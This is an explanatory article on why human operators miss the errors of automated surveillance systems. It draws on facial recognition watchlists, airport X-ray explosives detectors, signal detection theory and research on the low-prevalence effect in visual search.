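# Why Human Operators Fail to Correct the Errors of Automated Surveillance: Workload, Fatigue and Interface Design

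## How an automated system and its operator divide the work

Automated surveillance uses software to search camera feeds, X-ray images or records for threats or particular people. Airports use it to find explosives in baggage, police forces to find wanted people in crowds, some schools to detect guns in security camera footage, and governments to check travellers against lists of names. In most of these settings the software only picks out cases, and a human operator (called a screener at airport checkpoints) looks at each one and decides what happens next. Operators are usually expected to correct the software's errors by catching the threats it misses and releasing the people and bags it picks out by mistake.

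For example, a camera may film the entrance of a railway station while software compares every passing face with those on a watchlist, a stored list of people whom the police want to find. The software scores how similar the faces are and gives an alert if the score is above a threshold that the police have chosen beforehand. *Terminology*, a glossary from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines an alert in the same way. The operator compares the passer-by's face with the photograph on the list and then either sends an officer or clears the passer-by, which means deciding that the person is harmless and ending the consequences of the alert. If the score is below the threshold, nothing appears on the operator's screen.

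This division of work is older than facial recognition. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, called the operator an "alerted monitor" and gave examples from automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms.

### The four outcomes

Each passer-by is either on the watchlist or not, and the system either gives an alert or gives none, so there are four possible outcomes. An alert for someone on the watchlist is a hit, or true alert. No alert for someone on the watchlist is a miss, which engineers also call a false negative. An alert for anyone else is a false alert, also called a false positive or, in many studies, a false alarm. No alert for anyone else is by far the most common outcome, and Hanover College's teaching material on detection calls it a correct rejection.

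The hit rate is the share of real targets that the system detects. The false-alert rate is the share of harmless people that it flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, false alerts can make up most of the operator's queue even when the false-alert rate is low, if harmless people outnumber targets by thousands to one.

### A hundred thousand passers-by

Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. Prevalence, the share of inspected cases that contain a real target, is then 0.02%. Suppose also that the system has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alert rate of 0.1%. *Key performance metrics*, British police guidance from the College of Policing, recommends a false-alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios.

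Suppose a facial recognition system scans 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted. It correctly gives an alert for 16 of them and misses 4. It also gives an alert for 0.1% of the other 99,980, which is about 100 false alerts. The operator sees about 116 alerts, of which roughly one in seven is correct. That proportion depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and a real deployment can do far better. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were true. Those figures don't include wanted people the system missed.

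If the operator spends 10 seconds on each case, checking all 116 alerts takes about 19 minutes. To find the 4 missed people, the operator would have to check the 99,884 people who triggered no alert, which takes about 277 hours. The operator therefore finds one wanted person per 73 seconds of checking alerts, compared with one per 69 hours of checking everybody else. An operator who finished the alerts and spent the rest of an eight-hour shift checking unflagged people at random would get through about 2,760 of them and have roughly an 11% chance of finding even one of the four. These figures assume that the operator recognises every wanted face on sight, which nobody does.

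The hours required are only part of the difficulty. A false alert appears on the screen with the two photographs the operator needs to correct it, but after a miss the screen looks the same as it does after any of the 99,880 correct rejections. The operator therefore has no sign that there is a mistake to look for, and the police cannot count misses from ordinary operation. The College of Policing explains that to measure the hit rate, a force has to put known people, such as its own officers, on a test watchlist and compare the number of times they pass the camera with the number of alerts.

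If the system detects 80% of wanted people and the operator looks only at its alerts, correctly confirming 90% of the true ones, the two together detect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is less than the system detects alone. The operator can remove false alerts but cannot add people the system missed. Researchers call the failure to notice a target that the system missed an omission error, and in this arrangement the operator commits it by doing the job as designed.

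### Threshold, sensitivity and criterion

The obvious response to four misses is to lower the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how any observer (human or machine) tells targets from everything else, can be used to calculate how many more.

The theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well it tells targets from non-targets, from its criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before answering "target". A machine's criterion is its threshold. If the similarity scores of harmless passers-by form one bell curve and those of wanted people form a second one further up the scale, sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks divided by their standard deviation (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Wanted people who score above the threshold are hits, and harmless people who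 score above it are false alerts, so moving the threshold changes the number of both.

If the two curves are equally wide, a hit rate of 80% with a false-alert rate of 0.1% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.9. Keeping that value fixed and moving only the threshold gives the following results for the same 100,000 people:

| Threshold | Hit rate | True alerts | Misses | False alerts | Time to check all alerts |
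|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 19 | 1 | about 1,110 | about 3 hours 8 minutes |
| As in the example | 80% | 16 | 4 | about 100 | about 19 minutes |
| Higher | 60% | 12 | 8 | about 12 | about 4 minutes |

The software is equally good in all three rows. Lowering the threshold finds three more wanted people but produces about a thousand more false alerts, each flagging a member of the public whom the operator must clear. Raising it doubles the number of misses, but half the alerts in the queue are then correct, so a supervisor who looks only at the queue would probably call the change an improvement. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires higher sensitivity, for example from a better camera or algorithm.

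Fields differ in how they balance missed events against false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers in safety-related workplaces usually follow a "fail-safe approach". They set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. The College of Policing, by contrast, warns forces and vendors against focusing too closely on the hit rate, because the false-alert rate may rise with it.

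### How operators respond to alerts and to silence

Researchers distinguish two ways an operator can go along with an automated system. Compliance is acting as the system suggests when it gives an alert. Reliance is acting as it suggests when it gives no alert, which in practice means assuming that all is well. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, point out that an operator can take either too far, by accepting every alert without checking it (over-compliance) or by no longer monitoring because no alert has come (over-reliance).

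Different errors affect compliance and reliance. In the research that Drnec and colleagues review, people who meet many false alerts comply less and spend time verifying each alert before they respond. In the extreme case, called the cry-wolf effect, operators ignore true alerts after experiencing many false ones. People rely on the system less and monitor it more after a miss, when it fails to give an alert it should have given, but only if they see the miss. The operator in the station sees about a hundred false alerts a day and normally no misses. One would therefore expect compliance to fall while reliance stays high, however many misses there are.

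High reliance can also be reasonable rather than lazy. About one in 25,000 of the people who trigger no alert is wanted, so an operator who assumes the system is right about any one of them is almost certain to be correct. Over a whole day, though, that assumption lets four wanted people through.

How carefully the operator can check alerts depends on workload, the demand that the number, pace and difficulty of decisions place on limited time and attention. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, found dozens of definitions in use and no universally accepted one, but most compare a task's demands with the resources a person has available. Some add that the balance changes from moment to moment, which matters a good deal in surveillance. Over a ten-hour day, 116 alerts average about one every five minutes and take up about 3% of the operator's time. With the lower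 threshold from the table, an alert comes every 32 seconds on average, and checking takes up about 31% of the time. Because crowds arrive in bursts, the operator can fall behind even when the average workload is manageable. For example, ten alerts in one minute take 100 seconds to check.

The other 97% of the day has its own cost. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a period of continuous watching goes on. Sensitivity and criterion are useful here again, because an operator who detects less after an hour may have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or may have begun to want more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate add another possibility: the operator may for a while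 have looked away or thought about something else. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these contributes. (The rarity of targets has an effect of its own, separate from time on watch: it makes observers more reluctant to report one.)

### One sign to flag, every sign to clear

A false alert is easier to correct than a miss, but clearing is still harder than flagging because of the logic of searching.

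Suppose a bag on the X-ray screen holds 20 objects. The screener can pull it aside after seeing one object that looks like a knife, but has to be satisfied about all 20 to let it through. If a searcher inspects N items one by one and a single target is equally likely to be any of them, finding it takes (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 inspections on average. For 20 objects, that is an average of 10.5 inspections to find a target, compared with 20 to conclude that there is none.

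Laboratory measurements come close to this ratio. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2020) describes an experiment in which observers looked for a patch of plastic among patches of stone, with one to four patches on the screen. Each additional patch added 35 milliseconds to the response when the plastic was there and 81 milliseconds when it was not. Real searches don't follow the formula exactly, because people use colour and context to skip items. They also don't keep reliable track of which items they have rejected, so they can't rely on knowing when they have checked everything. Wolfe proposes that they stop when continuing no longer seems a good use of their time. A thorough searcher therefore inspects all N items before reporting that nothing is there, but a hurried one may well inspect fewer and give the same answer.

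The rule that one sign is enough also produces many wrongful flags. If each harmless object has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This chance rises with the number of objects a screener or system inspects.

Even after a complete search, failing to find a knife is weaker evidence than finding one. A screener who finds no knife in a bag has little reason to conclude that it contains none unless they would have noticed one. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin to check that their sense of smell works. On this view, every judgement that something is absent depends on a belief about one's own ability to detect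 it. In experiments with faint images, people take longer to decide that a target is absent than that it is present, and they are less confident that it is absent even when they are right.

How hard clearing is depends a great deal on what the flag claims. Mazor notes that people infer absence more confidently when they know exactly where the thing would have been. An alert that marks one object in a bag gives the screener one object to examine. An alert that a passer-by is a particular wanted man can collapse on a single solid fact, such as proof that he is in prison. "This person may be dangerous" names no place to look and no fact that would settle it, so the list of signs to rule out has no natural end. (Whoever clears such a person may also have to answer for it later, which is a problem of incentives and comes on top of the problem of search.)

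### Remedies that pull against each other

Correcting misses and clearing wrongful flags are therefore different tasks. When looking for misses, the operator has to search a very large number of cases, almost none of them targets, with no hint of where to look. When clearing a wrongful flag, the operator already has the case but needs enough time and information to conclude that it is not a target, and the authority to make that decision final.

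A measure that helps with one task can harm the other. Suppose the station, worried about its four misses, hires enough operators to check all 99,884 unflagged people, and these operators wrongly stop only 1% of the harmless ones. They might find all four wanted people, but they would also stop about 1,000 innocent ones, ten times as many as the software flagged by mistake. Suppose instead that the station, worried about wrongful stops, tells its operator to send an officer only when the match is beyond doubt. Police will stop fewer innocent people, but the operator will also dismiss some of the 16 true alerts, and those wanted people will then be as hard to find as the four the system missed.

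## Airport explosives detectors and the bombs they do not mark

At most airport checkpoints, a screener inspects an X-ray image of every cabin bag, even if the explosives detector has found nothing in it, whereas the operator at the railway station never looks at the passers-by whom the software ignores. Experimenters can put simulated bombs into the X-ray images, so they know which ones the detector missed and can count how many of those the screeners find. Few settings offer such a direct test of whether trained professionals correct an automated miss.

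### Red frames and second searches

The detector is software in the checkpoint's X-ray machine. It alerts the screener by drawing a red frame around any part of the image that might be explosive material. If it marks nothing, the screener sees a plain X-ray image. The software searches only for explosives, so screeners must find guns and knives themselves.

Airports deal with marked bags in two ways. In on-screen resolution, a screener examines the framed area of the image. If it looks harmless, the bag goes back to the passenger. Otherwise a second screener opens the bag or swabs it for traces of explosive. In automatic referral, every marked bag is opened or swabbed, however the first screener judges the image. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre for airport security, describes both practices. According to CASRA's *Science & Security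 Issue 25* (2021), most countries use automatic referral, and the rest prefer on-screen resolution because it reduces the number of searches. Some detectors falsely mark a fifth of all harmless bags, and searching that many would slow a checkpoint badly.

### Sixteen bombs inside electronic devices

European rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags at checkpoints with good enough detectors. This speeds up the queue but gives the screener a more cluttered image. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) studied the effect on detection in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They tested 100 professional screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 98.

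Each screener judged 384 images, clicking "OK" or "NOT OK" within 15 seconds, a limit that many airports apply. Sixteen images contained a bomb inside an electronic device, half of them in laptops and half in everyday appliances such as kettles and speakerphones. Another 32 contained a gun or a knife inside such a device. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. The first had no detector and saw the devices separately in trays, the second had a detector and also saw them in trays, and the third had a detector but saw them inside packed bags.

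Experts placed the red frames by hand on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images. The resulting hit rate of 75% and false-alert rate of 9% were both within the range of detectors in use at the time. The researchers told the screeners these rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback, so the screeners knew that the detector would miss about one bomb in four.

Screeners still passed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. They also dismissed 42% of the true alerts in the tray group and 54% in the bag group. The totals below apply these rates to an average screener who sees all 16 bombs. The last row assumes that staff search every marked bag, that the search always finds the bomb, and that screeners treat unmarked bags as they did in the experiment.

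| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs reported, of 12 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Unmarked bombs reported, of 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Screener and detector together, of 16 | 8.6 (54%) | 6.2 (39%) |
| Detector alone, of 16 | 12 (75%) | 12 (75%) |
| Every marked bag searched, of 16 | 13.6 (85%) | 12.7 (80%) |

In both groups, the screener and the detector together did worse than the detector alone. Screeners in the tray group discarded, on average, five of the detector's twelve hits and added fewer than two bombs that it had missed. Those in the bag group discarded an average of six or seven hits and added less than one bomb. The detector still helped the tray group, which found significantly more bombs than the group that worked without one.

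Besides dismissing true alerts, screeners correctly dismissed about 30 of the 34 false alerts (87% in the tray group and 92% in the bag group). For every bomb they wrongly cleared, they spared five or six passengers a needless search.

### Failing to look and failing to recognise

When a screener passes a bomb that the detector didn't mark, Huegli and colleagues count it as an omission error, caused by relying too much on the detector. But a screener who looks carefully and doesn't recognise the bomb also clicks "OK", so the count includes both kinds of miss. The same screeners would probably have missed some of these bombs without a detector.

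There is some evidence that the screeners were still searching. The detector never marked a gun, yet all three groups found guns very well, and the detector didn't reduce the detection of knives. Screeners' trust in the detector, measured by questionnaire, had no significant relation to how often they followed it, whether or not it gave an alert. If misplaced trust were the main reason screeners passed unmarked bombs, one would expect the more trusting screeners to have passed more of them. The correlation was in that direction but weak (0.20).

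Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how clutter affected the screeners. Among marked images, the tray group reported 58% of the bombs and 13% of the harmless items, while the bag group reported 46% and 8%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 for both groups on these images, and about 1.1 for the tray group and 1.0 for the bag group on unmarked images. So the screeners who saw devices in bags seem to have told bombs from harmless images nearly as well as the others, but to have needed more evidence before clicking "NOT OK". This calculation uses group averages, and the two groups saw partly different images, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. If it is right, telling screeners what to do with a marked bag might help more than urging them to look harder.

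The figures for unmarked bombs also rest on very few images. Each screener saw only four such bombs, two in laptops and two in other devices. Screeners let through 83% of those in laptops and 60% of the others, but one unusual image could account for much of that gap.

### Why screeners dismiss true alerts

Of the 46 red frames in the experiment, 12 marked a bomb, or 26%. The tray group accepted about 25% of all frames and the bag group about 18% (again arithmetic from the published rates). The closeness of the first pair may not be a coincidence. Two years earlier, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had tested 122 screeners with three simulated detectors, and CASRA gives these results:

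| Detector | Hit rate | False-alert rate | Share of alerts that were true | Share of alerts that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical detector, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alerts about as often as alerts were true, which psychologists call probability matching. They accepted true alerts more often than false ones, so their choices weren't random. But they were much worse at telling them apart with "bare" explosives, which have no detonator, battery or wires and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. With the typical detector, they ignored about half of the true alerts on bare explosives, which Hügli and colleagues call a strong cry-wolf effect.

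Matching is a poor strategy for a screener who can't tell which frames are right. The 2022 experiment had 34 false alerts and 12 true ones, so such a screener should have sent every marked bag to be searched, as long as missing a bomb is worse than about three needless searches.

Real bombs are far rarer than that. Suppose one bag in ten million contains a bomb. A detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alert rate of 9% would then give about 1.2 million false alerts for each true one. At three minutes a search, checking them all would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. That still seems a reasonable amount of work to save an airliner, but an airport with long queues would want screeners to clear most of these bags on the screen. Screeners also see too few true alerts to learn much about them from experience. Tests with simulated explosives raise the share of images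 that show an explosive to about 1–2%, according to CASRA. At 1.5%, only about 6% of the typical detector's alerts would be true. If screeners still accepted alerts in proportion to the share that are true, they would accept one in 16, although none of the three detectors in the 2020 experiment had a share nearly that low.

### Ordinary bombs are a different task

Screeners did much better in a later experiment. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 screeners from one airport, who each judged 534 images of cabin bags. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb with the usual parts, not built into an electronic device. The detector marked 48 of the 64, a hit rate of 75%, as in 2022. Together, the screener and the detector found 90–93% of the bombs.

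These figures give a minimum for the share of unmarked bombs that screeners found. If screeners accepted every true alert, the marked bombs account for 75 percentage points of the joint hit rate, and the other 15 to 18 points must come from the unmarked bombs. Unmarked bombs were 25% of the total, so screeners found at least 60–72% of them, and more if they dismissed any true alerts. The 2020 experiment gives a similar result. Screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs, depending on the detector, and one detector marked only 21% of explosives. Even if screeners using that detector had the lowest hit rate, 79%, and accepted all its true alerts, they found 58 of every 79 unmarked bombs, or 73%.

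Airport screeners using the same general kind of detector missed 60–82% of the unmarked bombs in one experiment and at most about 40% in another. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what screeners learn to recognise. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them, and trained screeners know these parts well. A laptop also has a battery, circuits and wires, so a bomb inside it doesn't stand out. The screener can't see what the detector has missed or why it gave an alert, so the same person can comply too little with alerts and rely too much on the detector when it gives none.

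The two experiments differ in more than difficulty. In 2025, 60% of alerts were true (48 of 80), against 26% in 2022, and this alone should have made screeners more willing to accept them. Bombs were also more common (12% of images against 4%), and the researchers excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which raises the average a little. But comparisons within individual experiments also support the difficulty explanation. In 2022 the researchers randomly assigned screeners to trays or bags and kept the detector's hit rate and false-alert rate the same, and the bag group still did worse on every kind of bomb decision. In 2020 the same screeners, with the same detector, handled complete bombs well and bare explosives badly.

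Screeners correct the detector's misses when they could have found the bomb without it. They help least with disguised bombs, for which an airport would most want a second check.

### A frame in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment was designed mainly to study a third kind of error, the miscue, in which the detector marks a harmless object in a bag that contains a real threat elsewhere. The bag needs to be searched, but not because of the marked object. For example, the detector might frame a block of cheese while a knife lies at the other end of the bag.

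Each of the three groups in the experiment used a detector that gave 32 wrong alerts. For the first group, all were on harmless bags. For the second, all were miscues, 16 in bags with a gun and 16 in bags with a knife. For the third, half were miscues. Screeners also had to click on the object they considered a threat, so they got no credit for rejecting the right bag because of the wrong object.

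Screeners in the two groups with miscues found significantly fewer knives than those in the first group, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. Only half of the knives in the second group had a misplaced frame in the same bag. If the whole loss fell on those bags, the frame lowered detection there by about 16 points, but the experiment doesn't establish that the loss was limited to them.

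The screeners recognised many miscues as wrong and accepted them less often than ordinary false alerts. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue causes people to stop searching, which would fit earlier research on searches for more than one target. A screener who has examined the framed cheese and found it harmless may feel finished with the bag, although the rest of it is still unchecked.

The third group, with its mixture of errors, did no better on knives than the second, despite having half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In the second group, a wrong frame always meant that a weapon was somewhere else in the bag, so screeners may have learned to keep looking. Screeners using a real detector get no such hint, because nearly all its wrong alerts are on harmless bags.

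### Searching every marked bag

All this favours automatic referral, and the research group behind these experiments has recommended it, or an equivalent instruction to screeners, since 2018. By calculation, it would raise the joint hit rate in the 2022 experiment from 54% to 85% with devices in trays, and from 39% to 80% with devices in bags. These figures depend on two assumptions, but automatic referral would still do better if either were wrong. Screeners might pay less attention to unmarked bags once they know that marked ones are searched anyway, but even if they found no unmarked bombs, the joint hit rate would fall only to the detector's own 75%. The second search might also miss some bombs, but that would lower the hit rate of on-screen resolution too, because bags that screeners reject go to the same search.

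Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, directly compared how screeners from two airports performed with no detector, with on-screen resolution and with automatic referral. Automatic referral gave the best detection but also slightly more false alerts, which the researchers considered acceptable in operation. Experienced screeners needed the detector only for bare explosives, while those with less than a year in the job also benefited substantially from it with complete bombs.

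How well referral works depends mostly on the detector's false-alert rate. CASRA cites simulations in which a checkpoint could search 5% of all bags without extra staff, and describes 20% as impractical. Newer detectors use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag. Manufacturers and airports expected them to reach false-alert rates below 5%, at which point the main argument for on-screen resolution would largely disappear.

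My one reservation is that referral moves the false alerts to the search table, where somebody else has to deal with them. In the 2022 tray group, about 61% of the marked bags that screeners rejected contained a bomb, but under automatic referral only 26% would have. A person who opens bag after bag and finds nothing could also start to search less thoroughly. They would at least have the bag in front of them and a chemical test at hand, whereas the screener has only a picture and 15 seconds. The test also has to suit the threat. A swab for explosives won't reveal the knife in a bag with a miscue, so a swab alone could repeat the screener's mistake.

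Huegli and colleagues still want screeners to inspect every image for bombs as well as for guns and knives, because referral does not help find a bomb that the detector fails to mark.

### How far the experiments carry over to a checkpoint

The experiments used simulators in quiet rooms, without passengers, and with the break that European rules require after about 20 minutes of screening. The 2022 and 2025 experiments each used a single airport. Threats were also much more common than at working checkpoints, where only about 2–4% of bags contain one, even counting test images and covert tests. People tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, so the real hit rates are probably lower, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at a working checkpoint than in their experiment.

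Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, is an author of all four studies. I see no particular reason to distrust the results, only some of which are unflattering to screeners, but replication by an unconnected group would be useful. The absolute percentages are the weakest part. The comparisons between groups who did the same task under different conditions are more likely to hold elsewhere.

### Software that also marks guns and knives

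Airports have begun to install AI systems that mark guns, knives and other prohibited items as well as explosives. If such a system works well, it also marks the knife in a bag with a miscue. But screeners then have one less reason to look at unmarked bags. In the experiments above, they had to search every image for weapons and could find an unmarked bomb while doing so.

In April 2026, Smiths Detection (2026), a manufacturer of X-ray scanners, announced a European certification for its system and said this "clears the way for alarm-only screening". According to the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today, the design lets operators skip routine image review and look only at bags that need intervention. Germany and the Netherlands had already approved the system. Hold baggage is screened in a similar way. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 21* (2019) describes how images with an alert go to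 remote screeners, who resolve them on screen.

Alarm-only screening makes the checkpoint similar to the railway station. The earlier experiments suggest how much detection an airport would lose. With a detector that marks 75% of bombs, and with every marked bag searched, the screener's look at unmarked bags raised the hit rate by about 10 percentage points for devices in trays, 5 for devices in bags, and at least 15 for ordinary bombs. The loss would be smaller with a better detector. Whether it is acceptable depends on the hit rate for each kind of threat, and a certificate that the system meets a standard does not show what screeners and the system together will miss.

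There is still little evidence on how screeners work with these systems. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment on how long screeners look at threats with and without the software, but the analysis was not yet finished. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint with guns, knives, scissors and cutters, and compared systems that classified 70%, 80% or 90% of images correctly. With a simple danger-or-safe alert, the students acting as screeners improved on the system's own sensitivity by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. Unlike the airport screeners with disguised bombs, they improved on the system at every level of accuracy, though by less as it became more accurate.

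I treat these numbers as suggestive at most. Zhou analysed 18 students, six for each level of reliability, and excluded one participant because his accuracy was below the system's. The study tested whether people improve on the system, so excluding him removed a result that counted against them.

Zhou also tried a mode that hid every image the system judged safe, much as alarm-only screening would. Students with the 70% system found this unacceptable and said they felt compelled to check the "safe" images themselves. Students with the 90% system gave this mode their highest trust ratings, although only the ratings for perceived reliability differed significantly between modes. In the 90% group, the hidden images contained three of every 30 forbidden items.

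## Why rare threats are missed, and test images as a remedy

The airport experiments probably overstated how well screeners perform at work, because they included many threats. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters whenever a person looks for threats that a machine has missed, because a good machine misses very few.

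### From one picture in two to one in a hundred

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They reported a target that wasn't there only 0.03% of the time.

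The effect seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. Boredom could also explain part of it, because an observer has to go through 2,000 pictures to meet 20 targets at 1% prevalence, compared with 40 pictures at 50%. In a follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues therefore mixed targets of different frequencies in one series, so that observers were equally bored and tired for all of them. About half of the pictures contained a target. Observers missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. Frequent practice at finding one kind of target doesn't keep observers from missing the others.

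The same thing happens with X-ray images of luggage. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when 20 were spread over 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were spread over 1,000 bags.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested US airport officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were scarce again. Practice could explain some of the carry-over, since the officers were new to the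 job.

Few laboratory experiments use targets rarer than 1%, because they would need too many pictures. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches and describes the relationship as logarithmic, meaning that the detection rate falls by about the same number of percentage points each time an item's frequency halves. Players of a phone game have less at stake than screeners, but 0.15% is more than seven times the share of wanted people in the railway station example.

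Nearly all of this evidence comes from still pictures, whereas many operators watch moving scenes. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, simulated two hours of surveillance with several cameras. People missed about 45% of threats when there were 2 and about 25% when there were 25. As with still pictures, they missed a larger share when threats were rarer, although two threats per session give only a coarse measure of each person's miss rate.

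### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

There are two main explanations, and both could be true. One is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) describes how searchers give up a little sooner after a success and later after an error. When targets are rare, almost every "no" is correct, so searches get shorter and shorter. A miss slows searchers down only if they find out about it.

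The other explanation is that people look just as long but want more evidence before they report a target. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises while their sensitivity stays the same.

The two explanations imply different patterns of false alarms, meaning cases where a person wrongly says "yes" to a harmless picture. Someone who stops searching a quarter sooner will miss roughly a quarter more of the targets and avoid roughly a quarter of the harmless objects that might have fooled them, so hits and false alarms should fall in about the same proportion. A stricter criterion for saying "yes" can reduce false alarms much more steeply than hits when false alarms are already rare, because only the most misleading harmless pictures still meet it.

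*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports an experiment in enough detail to compare these predictions. Ten observers looked for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food. Sensitivity (d′) is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion (c) is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher c means that the observer needs more evidence before reporting a tool. The last two columns show d′ and c calculated from the published averages.

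| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Between the first row and the last, hits fell by 23% and false alarms by 91%, while d′ stayed the same and the criterion more than doubled. If the observers had simply stopped sooner, false alarms would also have fallen by about 23%, and d′ would have dropped to about 3.0. The match between the two d′ values is a little too close to take literally, since the ten observers made only about 17 false alarms in the whole experiment.

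*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding with much more data. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. Lower prevalence raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

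Eye-movement research shows that people miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of this research, people look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who were looking for two letters, each present in 10% of the displays. Without help, the students missed 32% of the letters. In 18% of the displays with a target, their eyes never landed on it, and in 14% they looked at it but still answered "no".

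Attempts to fix the first problem alone have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at yet. Neither of these removed the prevalence effect, but a change of instructions did. When experimenters asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, people often picked the real target even when targets were rare. But this makes people pick an object from every harmless bag, so other researchers then asked whether that object was actually a target, and the prevalence effect came back. People could apparently find the right object and then decide it wasn't a target.

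At very high prevalence, the criterion moves the other way. In an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, and observers' false alarms rose. Their frequent "yes" answers did not get faster, as they should have if the prevalence effect were only a matter of answering too fast when one answer is nearly always right.

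### Is it a mistake to expect nothing?

It is sensible, up to a point, to want more evidence for a rare event. An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should say "target" only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to arise from a picture with a target as from a harmless one, where p is the prevalence. This ratio is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. But the rule treats a missed bomb and a needless search as equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio becomes (1 − p)/(p × k). An observer at 1% prevalence who considers a miss 99 times as bad should therefore require the same strength of evidence as one at 50% who considers the two errors equally bad.

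Telling people how bad a miss is does not solve the problem. Fleck and Mitroff told their observers to treat the task like airport security, where no dangerous item may get through, and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. The observers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Prevalence seems to affect people partly through habit, which instructions do little to change.

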